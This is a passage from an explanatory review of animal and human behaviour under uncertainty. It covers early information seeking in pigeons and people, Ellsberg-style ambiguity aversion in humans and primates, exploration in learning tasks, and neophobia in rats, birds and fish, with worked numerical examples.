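The boost has to be large to explain the pigeons' preference. Suppose food is worth 1 and ordinary anticipation adds another 1. The uninformative option is then worth 0.5 × (1 + 1) = 1. The informative option is worth 0.2 × (1 + boosted anticipation), so pigeons would prefer it only if good news made anticipation more than four times as strong as usual. Pigeons do sometimes peck vigorously while waiting for food after unexpected good news, and are much calmer when the same food was certain from the start.

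If savouring matters, early news should be more attractive when the wait is longer. Iigaya and colleagues tested this with 14 men, who waited for an erotic picture that appeared half the time. The men were indifferent to early news when the wait was 2.5 or 7.5 seconds but preferred it at 20 and 40 seconds. A second experiment with 31 participants gave the same pattern. The model predicts this, but a longer wait also means more time in uncertainty, so someone who simply disliked not knowing would show the same trend. The model could account for the indifference at short delays only if the absence of a picture was treated as unpleasant, so that dread cancelled out savouring, which the researchers had not expected.

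Brain recordings have not separated the two accounts either. *The neural encoding of information prediction errors during non-instrumental information seeking* found responses in people that fit both. Savouring helps explain why some of Kobayashi and Ravaioli's participants asked about the prize that was likely to be worth more, but it fits the results on risk less well. If people sought news because good results weigh more heavily than bad ones, the people who liked gambling should have been the ones who wanted news about uncertain payouts, but Bromberg-Martin and colleagues found that people who disliked gambling wanted it too.

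### Giving up a hopeless chase

Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that the birds choose this way because early information is usually useful in nature. A predator that sees its prey escape can hunt elsewhere, whereas a bird that sees the no-food colour in the laboratory still has to wait out the ten seconds. If the bird's ancestors could always abandon a hopeless chase, it may never have evolved to count such waiting against an option.

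Over ten choices, the informative option yields two meals and the uninformative one five, each in 100 seconds of waiting. A bird that ignores the waiting after bad news counts only 20 of those seconds for the informative option, so that option seems to yield a meal every 10 seconds and the other a meal every 20. Cutting the informative option's chance of food doesn't change this calculation, because the bird still counts 10 seconds per meal, so the rule predicts the starlings' persistence at 10%.

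The researchers then moved the informative colours to the end of the wait for another group of starlings. These birds had no waiting time left to ignore after bad news, and they almost always chose the richer option. Savouring and relief from uncertainty would also be weaker this late in the wait, so the result shows that early timing matters but not why.

Ignoring hopeless waits would also not be enough to make the starlings' choice a good one in nature. The rule leaves out the time it takes to find the next prey, which the researchers assume birds disregard when comparing options. With a search time of s seconds, a ten-second chase and the freedom to abandon hopeless chases at once, the 20% prey is better only if

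0.2 ÷ (s + 2) > 0.5 ÷ (s + 10)

which requires s to be less than about 3.3 seconds. In the experiment, 25 seconds passed between trials. At that spacing, even a bird that was free to leave would have got almost twice as much food from the 50% option. The rule also failed, in its original form, to explain why rats give up the informative option when it becomes very costly.

The birds' choices are therefore weak evidence for a desire to know. Macaques provide better evidence that curiosity is a drive separate from expected gain, because they give up reward for information they cannot use, and give up more when it resolves more uncertainty. People sometimes want information even when they have no reward left to anticipate. *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking* examined people who sought information about what they had missed, although a player who expects more rounds might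 hope to learn from it.

A desire for information for its own sake could account for some directed exploration. Someone who enjoys gaining information would sometimes try the less familiar slot machine even on the last turn of a game. But a constant desire for information, like a constant preference for novelty, cannot explain why players explore more in longer games.

### Electric shocks and bad news

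Curiosity can also lead people to do things they expect to be unpleasant. In an experiment in Hsee and Ruan's *The Pandora Effect* (2016), 54 students waited in a room with ten pens they could click to pass the time. Half saw five red pens that gave an electric shock and five green ones that did not. The other half saw ten yellow pens and knew only that some gave shocks. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes*, students with yellow pens clicked about five, while those with red and green pens clicked about two red and one green.

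Scientific American's *Curiosity Is Not Intrinsically Good* reports that half the pens were live in both groups. Five clicks on yellow pens would therefore give about 2.5 shocks on average, only slightly more than the two that informed students chose to receive. The informed students clicked more red pens than green, so boredom or curiosity about the shock itself must also have played a part. The pens also differ from the monkeys' cues because students could avoid every shock by not clicking.

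In a later experiment, participants could click 48 buttons, each of which played the sound of either running water or fingernails on a chalkboard. They clicked about 39 when most of the labels hid which sound would play and about 28 when most revealed it, and those who faced mostly hidden sounds were less happy afterwards. In another experiment, which used hidden pictures of insects, people clicked less if they first had to predict how they would feel.

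People sometimes prefer not to know, and a patient may leave a letter with test results unopened for a weekend when nothing could be done before Monday anyway. The model from Iigaya and colleagues allows for this if dread is stronger than savouring. Suppose good and bad results are equally likely, and that learning early would add 3 to the patient's pleasure if the result is good and 5 to their distress if it is bad. Opening the letter is then worth (0.5 × 3) − (0.5 × 5) = −1, so the patient does better to leave it closed.

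Animals do not consistently avoid bad news. Pigeons seem to ignore it, while Ajuwon and colleagues cite an experiment in which rats sought information about upcoming electric shocks. In a study by Bromberg-Martin and colleagues, a few people preferred gambles that kept the result hidden. Even they were generally less averse to learning the result when the payout was more uncertain, so a person can dislike getting news and still be somewhat drawn to it.

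## Ambiguity aversion in single choices and in learning tasks

People who pay to learn a result early may still refuse to bet when they do not know the odds. The economist Daniel Ellsberg described the standard example in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The other contains 100 balls, each red or black, in a ratio the chooser does not know. The chooser names a colour, draws a ball from either urn and wins $100 if the colour matches. People are usually indifferent between the colours but prefer the urn with the known mix.

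No single belief about the unknown urn can justify preferring the known urn for bets on both red and black. Someone who would rather bet on red from the known urn must think red has less than a 50% chance in the unknown one. If they also prefer the known urn for black, they must think black has less than a 50% chance too. But every ball is red or black, so the two chances must add up to 100%.

Suspicion that the experimenter has rigged the unknown urn is a weak reason for the preference, because the experimenter fills the urn before the chooser names a colour and so cannot know which colour to leave out. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa pointed out that the chooser can also remove the ambiguity by tossing a coin to pick the colour. If the unknown urn holds 90 red balls and 10 black ones, the chance of winning is then (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.5, and any other mix gives the same chance.

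### Valuing a bet by its worst case

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed the best-known model of Ellsberg's choices in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). In this model, the chooser considers a range of probabilities instead of a single one, values each option at its lowest average payoff under any probability in that range, and takes the option with the highest value.

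Suppose someone believes that the unknown urn holds between 40 and 60 red balls. A bet on red does worst if there are 40, and a bet on black does worst if there are 60. In its worst case, each bet is worth $40 on average. Either bet is worth $50 with the known urn, so this person would give up almost $10 to use the known urn instead. If they were sure that the number of red balls was between 49 and 51, they would give up only $1. The rule therefore predicts less aversion when there is less ambiguity.

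Optimism in the face of uncertainty means using the high end of the range instead. An optimist with the same beliefs would value either bet on the unknown urn at $60 and choose that urn over the known one.

The maxmin rule fails when the prize is unlikely. Suppose two urns hold balls of ten colours. The known urn has ten balls of each colour, and the other could have any mix. A $100 bet on green is worth $10 on average with the known urn. With the unknown urn, the worst case is no green balls, so under the rule the bet is worth nothing. Yet people often don't avoid ambiguity in such cases. Martin Kocher, Amrei Lahno and Stefan Trautmann tested more than 500 people for *Ambiguity Aversion Is Not Universal* (2018) and found the usual aversion when the chance of a gain was moderate. When the gain was less likely, or when people could lose money, they were indifferent to ambiguity or even sought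 it.

A more flexible rule also gives some weight to the best case. If the worst case counts for 60% and the best for 40%, a $100 bet on a completely unknown urn is worth $40, however many colours there are. The same bet is worth $50 on a known urn with two equally common colours and $10 on one with ten. Someone who always used these weights would therefore avoid ambiguity at even odds but accept it at long odds.

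The same rule is harder to fit to choices about losses. If drawing the named colour costs $100, the rule values the two-colour unknown urn at −$60 and the known one at −$50, so it still predicts a preference for the known urn. To describe people who are indifferent between the two or prefer the unknown one, we need a different weight for losses.

People also differ in their attitudes to ambiguity. *Ambiguity Aversion and Household Portfolio Choice Puzzles* (2016), by Stephen Dimmock and colleagues, reports a survey that asked more than 3,000 Americans questions based on Ellsberg's urns. At even odds, 52% of them avoided ambiguity, 38% sought it and 10% were indifferent. A group can therefore be averse to ambiguity on average even when a large minority prefers the unknown urn.

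Ambiguity aversion may also depend on age. In *Children do not exhibit ambiguity aversion despite intact familiarity bias* (Li, Brannon and Huettel, 2015), adults aged 19 to 27 avoided ambiguous gambles on three separate measures, while children aged 8 and 9 did not. The children did share the adults' bias towards familiar things, so a familiarity bias can occur without ambiguity aversion.

### Monkeys and apes

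In *Ambiguity aversion in rhesus macaques* (2010), Benjamin Hayden, Sarah Heilbronner and Michael Platt challenged explanations of ambiguity aversion that depend on language or on the fear of looking foolish after a bad bet. They trained four monkeys to choose between pairs of options on a screen that showed the chances of a large or small drink of juice. Occasionally, they hid this information for one option. The monkeys preferred the option whose odds they could see, even when this meant getting less juice, and the preference was stronger when more of the information was hidden. The preference gradually weakened as they learned how much juice the hidden options tended to give. People behaved similarly in a nearly identical game.

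In laboratory tasks, macaques usually prefer a gamble to a sure reward of similar average size, according to Heilbronner and Hayden (2013) in *Contextual Factors Explain Risk-Seeking Preferences in Rhesus Monkeys*. A dislike of variable rewards therefore does not explain why macaques avoid the hidden option. Heilbronner and Hayden argue that the tasks encourage gambling because the stakes are tiny, the next gamble follows within seconds and the animals learn the odds by experience. They expect the same conditions to make people and rats seek risk. If such details can reverse an animal's attitude to risk, comparisons between species tested in different ways are unreliable.

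In *Chimpanzees and bonobos distinguish between risk and ambiguity* (2011), Alexandra Rosati and Brian Hare tested 16 chimpanzees and 14 bonobos at two African sanctuaries. Each ape chose between a bowl of peanuts, which it liked moderately, and a gamble that could yield a large piece of banana or a slice of cucumber. Before each choice, the experimenter usually showed the ape the gamble's two possible results, which could be two pieces of banana, one piece of each food, or two slices of cucumber. On some trials the experimenter kept them covered with a lid, so the ape could not tell how likely the banana was.

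According to Duke Today (2010), the covered gamble gave banana half the time, as did the visible gamble with one piece of each food, but both species chose the covered one less often. Fear of the lid alone does not explain this, because they took the covered bowl when the only alternative was cucumber or nothing.

The cognitive science blog cogsci.nl reports that the apes' aversion was gone by the second test session, presumably because they had noticed that covered bowls were as rewarding as uncovered ones. After enough experience with covered bowls, an ape knows the odds even if it cannot see the food, so it faces risk instead of ambiguity. The loss of aversion therefore fits a dislike of unknown odds, but it also fits a simpler process in which the apes at first expected little from covered bowls and then learned otherwise.

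*Chimpanzee and Human Risk Preferences Show Key Similarities* (Haux, Engelmann and colleagues, 2023) found a stronger effect in a larger experiment. In it, 55 chimpanzees in Uganda and Kenya chose between a safe urn that always held one piece of food and a variable urn that held two pieces or none with equal chances, so both averaged one piece. The chimpanzees chose the variable urn in 55% of trials when they knew the odds, but in only 25% when they did not. Males chose it slightly more often than females when the odds were known (55% against 50%) and slightly less often when they were unknown (20% against 25%), so chimpanzees that take more known risks do not necessarily accept more ambiguity.

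Someone facing Ellsberg's unknown urn knows that the prize is $100, but the chimpanzees in these experiments were uncertain about both the possible contents of an ambiguous urn and their probabilities. Either uncertainty may have made them reluctant to choose it.

*Non-human primates use combined rules when deciding under ambiguity* (Romain, Broihanne and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with six species that seems to contradict the others. Thirty capuchins, macaques, orangutans, gorillas, chimpanzees and bonobos each received a medium-sized cracker, which they could keep or exchange for the contents of one of six cups, picked at random. Each cup held a large or a small cracker. In the ambiguous lotteries, covers hid two of the cups, and the animal could not work out what they held. None of the species avoided these lotteries, and the animals gambled often when they could see at least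 two large crackers.

But the sizes of the crackers made these gambles attractive even in the worst case. The crackers were equally thick, with areas of 16, 4 and 1 square centimetres. If an animal could see two large crackers and two small ones, the worst case was that both covers hid small ones, and the average cup would contain (2 × 16 + 4 × 1) ÷ 6 = 6 square centimetres of cracker. The animal already held a cracker of 4 square centimetres, so a maxmin chooser who valued crackers by size would accept the gamble. If all four visible crackers were small, the worst-case average would be only 1 square centimetre, and a maxmin chooser would refuse.

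Capuchins chose roughly as a maxmin chooser would, gambling about 81% of the time when they saw two large crackers and 5% of the time when they saw none. Romain and colleagues concluded that the capuchins ignored the covered cups, which would lead to the same choices in these lotteries. The experiment is good evidence that primates don't refuse every gamble with missing information, but it doesn't rule out that they discount what they cannot see. The animals also had many chances to learn, since they saw under the covers after each choice over 18 sessions of 28 lotteries.

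The primate studies suggest that ambiguity aversion does not require language or money. They do not show that people and apes inherited it from a common ancestor. The absence of aversion in 8- and 9-year-old children is a reason to doubt that they did, although an inherited tendency could appear later in development. In contrast to Hayden's experiment, Shahidi and colleagues conclude from the literature that macaques facing ambiguity tend to explore unknown options or look for information. An animal's response to ambiguity may depend largely on whether it expects to learn something useful from its choice.

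### Six options that keep changing

Learning tasks should weaken ambiguity aversion, because a player who tries an unknown option can use the result later. Yet the 62 players studied by Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts seemed to avoid options with high estimation uncertainty for about 500 rounds. In each round, they chose one of six locations on a board. At the three blue locations they could win 1 Swiss franc, lose 1 or get nothing, and at the three red ones the stakes were 2 francs. The odds at all the locations of one colour changed together without warning, with a chance in each round of 1 in 16 for blue and 1 in 4 for red.

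A location that a player had left alone for a while could be uncertain for two reasons. The player might have seen few results there, or its odds might have changed since the last visit. In their 2012 analysis Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts separated these reasons. For a location the player was not currently trying, they used

score = estimated value − estimation uncertainty + probability of a recent change

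They subtracted both the estimation uncertainty and the probability of a change from the estimated value of the location the player had just tried. Suppose a surprising loss at one red location makes a player 60% sure that the red odds have changed, and that every red location has an estimated value of 0.5 and an estimation uncertainty of 0.3. The two other red locations then score 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.8, and the one that produced the loss scores 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.4. Without a suspected change, all three would score 0.2.

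For 95% of the players, a model with only the adjustment for suspected changes fitted better than one with only the uncertainty penalty. Adding the penalty improved the fit further for 82%. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts call the first adjustment novelty seeking, but the locations were familiar and only their odds might have been new. The model raises the scores of the other locations while lowering the score of the current one, so a good fit could also mean that players left a location when its results surprised them, without being especially drawn to the alternatives.

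Habit does not explain the penalty, because Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts still found it when they allowed for repeated choices.

Avoiding poorly known locations also increased earnings. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts simulated 500 games of 500 rounds for each rule. Simulated players with an uncertainty penalty earned more than players with an uncertainty bonus or with neither, and players who combined the penalty with the adjustment for change earned the most. Information about red locations quickly lost its value because their odds lasted only four rounds on average. The simulated players also chose by softmax, which made them try other locations at random, so they may have had little need for an uncertainty bonus.

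Whether people track uncertainty in such a task seems to depend on what they know about the task. In the 2011 experiments, Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts ran the game again with different instructions. They replicated the penalty in 30 players who knew the odds would change. Among 43 players who were told only the rules and 32 who were told everything except that the odds could change, the model with the penalty did no better than a simple learning rule with no measure of uncertainty. Few of these players noticed the changes, and one described staying at a location through a run of bad results because it was "the good one".

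### Liking the new and avoiding the uncertain

In Nussenbaum and colleagues' hiding game, the adults behaved like those in Jeffrey Cockburn's 2022 study, seeking novelty and avoiding uncertainty. Children and adolescents liked new places about as much, but neither group clearly avoided uncertain ones:

| Age group | Chose the newer place | Chose the more uncertain place |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 59.1% | 52.7% |
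| Adolescents | 59.1% | 48.9% |
| Adults | 58.3% | 41.9% |

These figures come from choices between places with nearly equal expected rewards, so 50% would mean no preference. The children noticed the uncertainty, since they took longer to choose a place when its payoff was more uncertain, but they didn't avoid it. This resembles Li and colleagues' result with single gambles, although the two experiments measured different things.

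As in Cockburn's study, the adults minded uncertainty less when a place was new. So a person may try a new restaurant but not go back to one where they had a single forgettable meal, even though they know more about the one they have visited.

### Avoiding uncertainty when there is nothing to lose

Abir and colleagues removed rewards from the exploration phase, so participants' only reason to choose an option was to learn about it. The 194 participants explored four tables, each with two decks of coloured cards. On every trial they chose between two of the tables and turned over a card. After at least ten trials, a test could begin at any moment. Participants then learned which colour was worth money and had to say which deck on each table contained more of it, earning 25 cents for each correct answer.

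Abir and colleagues calculated how unsure a participant should be about each table, given the cards they had seen. Participants switched from seeking uncertainty to avoiding it when their combined uncertainty about the two tables passed 1.28 nats (a unit of entropy). This is close to the maximum of 1.39 nats, or 0.69 per table, for someone with no idea which deck is right at either table. It corresponds to being about 66% sure of the right deck at each table. Participants were above this threshold on 21.6% of trials.

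Some evidence fits the researchers' proposal that returning to the better-known table saves mental effort. Participants tended to choose the same table again, and they made these repeated choices faster and with less regard for how uncertain the tables were. Those who repeated their choices more also avoided uncertainty more when they knew little. When participants had not visited either table for a long time, their choices became more random, so poor memory alone did not produce the avoidance.

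The evidence that avoiding uncertainty saves effort is indirect, though. High uncertainty itself makes a choice harder, so Abir and colleagues could not simply compare decision times and used repeated choices as a substitute. Participants who avoided uncertainty more did better in the test overall, but they also sought it more at other times. Among participants who sought it equally, those who avoided it more did worse.

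### Effort, danger and low expectations

Effort is a plausible explanation for Abir and colleagues' results partly because the alternatives fit badly. No card carried a penalty, so participants had no danger to avoid. They also had no reason to expect smaller rewards from a poorly known table, since no table gave rewards during exploration. A habit learned in dangerous places might still have influenced them. Abir and colleagues compare their participants' behaviour to that of rats in an unfamiliar arena, which alternate between walking around and returning to a home base, but the rats may return because home is safer.

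Effort explains ambiguity aversion less well in Ellsberg's urn problem, where people compare only two bets and have no earlier draws to remember. It also doesn't easily explain why adults avoided uncertain hiding places but liked new ones, since they know just as little about a new place.

Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts prefer to explain the difference by the size of the possible losses. They suggest that people sought uncertainty in the clock task because they could lose little by exploring, and avoided it on the six-location board because they could lose more. But what players learned in the clock task also stayed useful, because the payoffs did not change, while what they learned on the board soon went out of date. Comparing the two tasks therefore cannot separate the effect of losses from the effect of short-lived information.

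In *Strategies for exploration in the domain of losses* (2017), Paul Krueger, Robert Wilson and Jonathan Cohen used a version of the Horizon task in which the machines gave points in some games and took them away in others. Players used directed and random exploration to a similar extent with gains and losses, and with losses they leaned more towards the lesser-known machine overall. This agrees with Kocher and colleagues' finding that people often accept ambiguity when they face losses. It counts against the idea that any threat of loss makes people avoid the unknown, although losing points in a game is much less serious than being poisoned.

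Low expectations are a third possibility, and researchers can easily mistake them for a dislike of uncertainty. Suppose a player of the hiding game has found a coin on four of eight visits to one place and has never tried another. By the researchers' formula, which assumes that every success rate is equally likely at the start, both places have an expected value of 0.5. A more pessimistic player, who starts out as if each place had already given one coin in four tries, would rate the familiar place at (4 + 1) ÷ (8 + 4) = 0.42 and the untried one at 0.25. This player would choose the familiar place only because it seems better, but the researchers would record the choice as avoidance of uncertainty.

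Such an expectation could even explain why people's preferences between better-known and lesser-known options differ for gains and losses. Suppose a player initially expects every slot machine to pay about zero and gives that expectation as much weight as one play. If a machine pays 60 points on its only play, the player's estimate is 60 ÷ 2 = 30. If another averages 60 over three plays, the estimate is 180 ÷ 4 = 45, so the player prefers the better-known machine. If the machines take these amounts instead, the estimates are −30 and −45, and the player prefers the lesser-known one. Neither preference requires the player to like or dislike uncertainty. To test this explanation, researchers would have to ask people what they expect from an untried option instead of assuming it.

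### When one person can do both

A person can dislike unknown odds and still explore. In the example of a known option that gives a reward of 1 half the time and an unknown one, trying the unknown option first was worth nothing with one choice left, 0.083 with two and 0.167 with three. Suppose the chooser dislikes making a first bet on unknown odds as much as losing 0.1. They will avoid the unknown option with one or two choices left but try it with three, because the information is then valuable enough to outweigh their dislike of ambiguity, which has not changed.

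The usual findings about ambiguity aversion and directed exploration don't contradict each other. In Ellsberg's problem, people bet only once, so avoiding the urn with unknown odds doesn't lower their expected winnings. In the long games of the Horizon task, players can use what they learn in later choices. The apes' behaviour also fits this explanation if they learned the odds from a few covered bowls.

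This account does not explain why people dislike unknown odds in a single bet, or why 38% of Dimmock and colleagues' respondents preferred them. It also does not explain Abir and colleagues' results, because their participants avoided the table they knew less about when they could gain only information and needed it most.

In the hiding game, each round lasted 15 choices, so adults could have used what they learned about an uncertain place in the rest of the round, yet on the whole they avoided such places. Some of this avoidance may have happened late in the rounds, when information had lost most of its value. In Cockburn's study, people avoided uncertain options mainly towards the end. But the number of choices left cannot explain why adults were drawn to a new place and avoided an uncertain one within the same game.

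## Neophobia: avoiding things because they are new

Many animals show neophobia, avoiding something or taking longer to approach it because it is new. A new thing in the wild may be a trap or a predator, whereas in the hiding game, where adults liked new places, the worst result was finding no coin.

To measure neophobia, researchers usually put a strange object beside an animal's familiar food and time how long the animal takes to touch the food. They also time the animal with the food alone, and subtract:

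neophobia score = delay with the new object − delay without it

A bird that takes 200 seconds with the object and 20 seconds without it scores 180. The subtraction is meant to remove delays unrelated to the object, but it does so only if they add the same amount to both times. If an overnight fast makes this bird four times faster in both tests, its times fall to 50 and 5 seconds and its score falls to 45, although the object is just as strange. A bird with little appetite can also get a low score. If it takes 15 minutes to start eating plain food and the test lasts 20, it cannot score more than 5 minutes.

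Animals outside the laboratory can also show less fear than they feel when they are in need. Stryjek (2026) found that wild rodents reacted less to the scent of local predators in winter, when they needed food and shelter more.

A noise or a moving cage door can startle an animal and delay it, so the control test, without the new object, needs the same disturbance. For example, in *Spatial neophobia is still not correlated with object neophobia*, Dusang, Henry and colleagues (2025) opened a divider between two cages on test days and wiggled it on control days.

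Curiosity about the object shortens the delay, so an animal that reaches the food quickly may be unafraid, or it may be afraid but curious. When there is no food, interest in the object is the only reason to approach, so the test may measure attraction to novelty (neophilia) instead of fear.

Neophilia may be a separate tendency, not just the absence of neophobia. Koizumi, Kiyokawa and colleagues (2021), in *Existence of wild brown rats (Rattus norvegicus)*, propose that one drive pushes an animal away from a new object and another pulls it closer. An animal with two strong drives would be torn between them, while an animal with two weak ones would ignore the object. A single scale from fear to curiosity could not distinguish these animals, because both would fall in the middle.

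### Wild rats and laboratory rats

Wild rats usually avoid new objects, such as an iron strip or a block of wood, that appear where they forage. Dennis Chitty and coworkers called this the "new object reaction" in the 1940s, and S. A. Barnett renamed it neophobia in 1958. *Avoidance of New Objects by the Black Rat, Rattus rattus* (Wallace and Barnett, 1990) reports that P. E. Cowan later found that black rats avoided a new object only in places they already knew, and that the same object did not stop them from exploring a newly opened area.

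Wallace and Barnett kept black rats in cross-shaped mazes. For eight of the rats, two arms of the maze were empty for a week, and then the researchers put a small metal or glass object, such as a spring or a marble, in each. Most of these rats took longer to enter those arms, and some were still slow 12 days later. Another 16 rats were used to having an object in each arm. When the researchers swapped one object for a different one, these rats entered as quickly as before. The swap may have been too small a change to bother them, or rats may react mainly to something appearing where there was nothing.

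Prolonged avoidance of this kind seems to occur only in rat species that live alongside people, and Wallace and Barnett suggest that it evolved because people kill rats. This wariness may well help rats avoid traps. In an experiment reported in *Species Specific Behavioural Patterns (Digging and Swimming) and Reaction to Novel Objects*, Stryjek, Modlińska and Pisula (2012) rarely trapped captive rats of wild stock, which were warier of new things than laboratory rats.

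Much of the difference between wild and laboratory rats seems to be inherited. Koizumi and colleagues cite studies in which the descendants of wild rats stayed neophobic after generations in a laboratory. Galef (1970) gave young wild rats to albino foster mothers and found that they grew up just as timid. Removing the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, made wild rats less timid.

But some wild rats do not avoid new objects. Koizumi and colleagues first put two plastic dolls at one end of rats' cages. Brown rats from a Tokyo park spent less time in that half, while laboratory rats spent more. When the researchers repeated the test with five rats from Tokyo's Tsukiji wholesale market, the dolls did not affect where these rats spent their time. Five laboratory rats again moved closer to the dolls.

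Koizumi and colleagues attribute the contrast to how people treated the rats. Health officials killed park rats until none seemed to be left. The market held only two culls a year, which removed about a quarter of its rats, and the staff tolerated the rest. The killing in the park may have left only the most cautious rats to breed, or the survivors may have learned to be careful. Because the rats were caught in the wild, the study can't separate inherited caution from learned caution, and five rats are too few to represent a whole market.

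The market rats also explored the dolls less than the laboratory rats did, as one would expect if they had little fear and little curiosity. Conflict between approach and avoidance would be better evidence for two drives. According to Stryjek, Modlińska and Pisula, John Calhoun reported in 1963 that wild rats repeatedly approach a new object in a familiar place and then flee from it.

### Small tastes of new food

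A rat that finds new food typically stretches its neck towards it, sniffs, takes a small sample and moves away (Modlinska and Stryjek, 2016, *Food Neophobia in Wild Rats (Rattus norvegicus) Inhabiting a Changeable Environment*). It eats more if it feels no ill effects, but if it falls ill within several hours, it avoids that food from then on. Taking only a small sample first limits the dose of any poison and still lets the rat learn whether the food makes it ill.

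A rat that tastes several new foods at once, however, will not know which one made it ill. It would do best to try one food and wait before trying the next. Beck, Hitchcock and Galef (1988), in *Diet sampling by wild Norway rats offered several unfamiliar foods*, tested whether rats do this. They gave laboratory-reared offspring of wild rats a cup of familiar food in its usual place and three cups of new food elsewhere. They gave other rats familiar food in all four cups.

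The rats ate the new foods more slowly, but they were no more likely to stick to one new cup at a time and waited no longer before moving to another. Eating slowly limited how much poison they might eat, but it didn't help them work out which food contained it.

Modlinska and Stryjek studied a colony of about 50 rats on a farm near Warsaw, where nobody had poisoned or trapped them for four years and the food varied widely. The researchers coated familiar pellets with spices such as cocoa, cardamom and curry. On the first day of a new flavour, the rats took longer to pick up the pellets and more often sniffed them and left. By the third day they were as quick as usual.

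Modlinska and Stryjek conclude that rats in such a changeable place aren't afraid of new food, partly because they saw no rat take small tastes. But the rats carried every pellet away before eating it, so the cameras could not have recorded how they ate.

Wariness of new food and of new objects may also have different causes. *The Norway rat, from an obnoxious pest to a laboratory pet* reports that laboratory rats are generally less neophobic than wild rats, but that a more recent study did not replicate early claims that laboratory rats are less wary of new food.

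### Comparing 136 species of birds

The ManyBirds project, which produced the study by Miller and colleagues, used the same test for birds as different as finches and cassowaries. The strange object was between a third and a half of the bird's size. It was blue, yellow, green and red, with some shiny parts but nothing resembling eyes, since eyes might have suggested a predator. It stood 10 to 20 centimetres from the food, and each bird had its control test on another day, usually within 48 hours. In the first round, 35% of the birds never touched the food while the object was there, so researchers know only the minimum delay for those birds.

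At some sites the researchers repeated the tests about two weeks later with a different object. Repeatability is the share of the variation in a measure that comes from lasting differences between individuals. It was 0.52 for delays with an object and 0.43 for delays without one, so some birds were consistently slower to start eating, with or without an object. For the neophobia score, which subtracts this general slowness, repeatability was 0.27 after the researchers allowed for traits such as diet. Individual birds differ consistently in neophobia, but a single test gives only a rough estimate of how neophobic a bird is.

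Miller and colleagues then looked for traits that predicted a species' score, allowing for how closely the species were related:

| Trait | Difference in neophobia score | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| One more type of food in the diet | −62 seconds | −109 to −13 |
| Not migrating, compared with migrating | −136 seconds | −275 to −6 |
| Living in places altered by people | +97 seconds | −12 to +211 |

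Species with narrow diets and species that migrate were more neophobic. The result for diet also held when the researchers analysed the two delays separately instead of subtracting one from the other. The result for migration is weaker, because in the separate analysis migratory birds were slower even without a strange object, and the extra delay that the object caused was not clearly longer for them (p = 0.086).

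About 90% of the birds lived in zoos or laboratories, so those from migratory species may never have migrated. More than half were tested with other birds present, which lengthened their delays.

Two hypotheses that grew out of work by the ornithologist Russell Greenberg predicted these links. According to the Neophobia Threshold Hypothesis, fear of new things keeps a species specialized by stopping it from trying new foods and habitats. According to the Dangerous Niche Hypothesis, neophobia protects animals that face more danger, such as migrants, which stop in many places without staying long enough to learn what is safe there.

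Birds that eat many foods and birds that visit many places both meet a lot of new things, but the two hypotheses predict that the first group will be bolder and the second more cautious. The difference could arise because resident birds have time to learn about their surroundings, while migrants have to move on. The study did not measure how much the birds had learned.

A correlation across species also cannot show which trait came first. Fear of new food might have kept some species' diets narrow. Alternatively, species that already depended on one food might have gained little from trying others, so evolution favoured caution. Or specialists might meet less variety during their lives and find any change more alarming. Correcting for relatedness keeps closely related species from counting as independent cases, but it does not show which explanation is right. The correlation does not show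 that the more neophobic birds within a species eat fewer foods, either.

### Growing up with danger

Experiments can test the effect of danger directly by exposing only some animals to signs of predators. Feyten, Ramnarine and Brown (2023) report in *Microhabitat conditions drive uncertainty of risk and shape neophobic responses* that guppies became more neophobic after signs of more predators and of more kinds of predator, though the variety of predators mattered less than the overall level of risk.

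This caution can save lives. *A neuro-behavioural model of neophobia* (Dorfman, Subach and Scharf, 2026) describes an experiment by Maud Ferrari and colleagues on young coral reef fish that had never met a predator. Fish exposed to predator cues in captivity survived better after their release into the wild. This is stronger evidence for a protective effect than the comparison of bird species, because the experimenters decided which fish were exposed to the cues.

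Feyten and colleagues explain such results by the danger of learning from experience. A fish that learns which animals are predators by meeting them may not survive the encounter. In dangerous water it is safer to treat any unfamiliar animal as a threat, even if the fish misses some meals and chances to mate. If an animal proves harmless, the fish can become less wary of it later.

### New objects and new places

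If neophobia were one general trait, an animal that fears new objects should also fear new places. Researchers found no such link in an earlier study of house sparrows, but the new place contained no food, so the birds may have entered out of curiosity. Dusang and colleagues repeated the test with 26 wild-caught sparrows and put food in the new cage. On other days, they gave the birds food in their home cage with objects such as gold jingle bells or a purple plastic egg.

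Both tests slowed the birds down, and each bird was fairly consistent within each test. But sparrows that were slow to feed near new objects were not reliably slow to feed in a new cage. The correlation was 0.33, which could have arisen by chance in so small a group (p = 0.094). The true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to 0.6, so the results rule out a very close link but not a moderate one. The researchers compared raw delays, which hunger should have pushed in the same direction, so the low correlation is somewhat stronger evidence against a close link.

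Feyten and colleagues found a similar mismatch among guppies in 42 pools of two Trinidadian rivers. They timed how long the fish took to inspect a brightly painted model fish and to enter a white plastic box containing food. The pools' rankings on the two measures were only weakly correlated (0.17, where 1 would mean the same order). The rankings used pool averages, not scores for individual fish.

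### Is anything wholly new?

Dorfman and colleagues argue that animals never experience anything as completely new. The brain compares each unfamiliar thing with what the animal already knows, much as people see faces or moths in an inkblot. In their model, an animal avoids a new object because it resembles something the animal already fears.

In one analogy, an animal's knowledge is a stretch of sand on which similar things lie close together. Raindrops wet patches around the things the animal fears, and a new object frightens the animal if it lands on a wet patch. Animals start life with a few large patches, because inborn fears are broad. Harmless encounters shrink the patches and bad experiences add new ones. How neophobic an animal is therefore depends on its bad experiences, its good experiences with things it once feared, its inborn fears, and how readily it learns fears and extends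 them to similar things.

The model explains the fish raised with danger, since each frightening cue adds a patch. It also explains why a sparrow might fear bells but not cages, because the two lie far apart on the sand. It could also account for some puzzling results from cities. Greggor, Clayton and colleagues (2016), in *Street smart*, found that urban birds approached litter faster than rural birds did, perhaps only because they had learned that litter is safe. *Experience affects novel object aversion and the use of human cues* found that urban crows were no bolder than rural ones toward a strange lamp, and were more wary by one measure.

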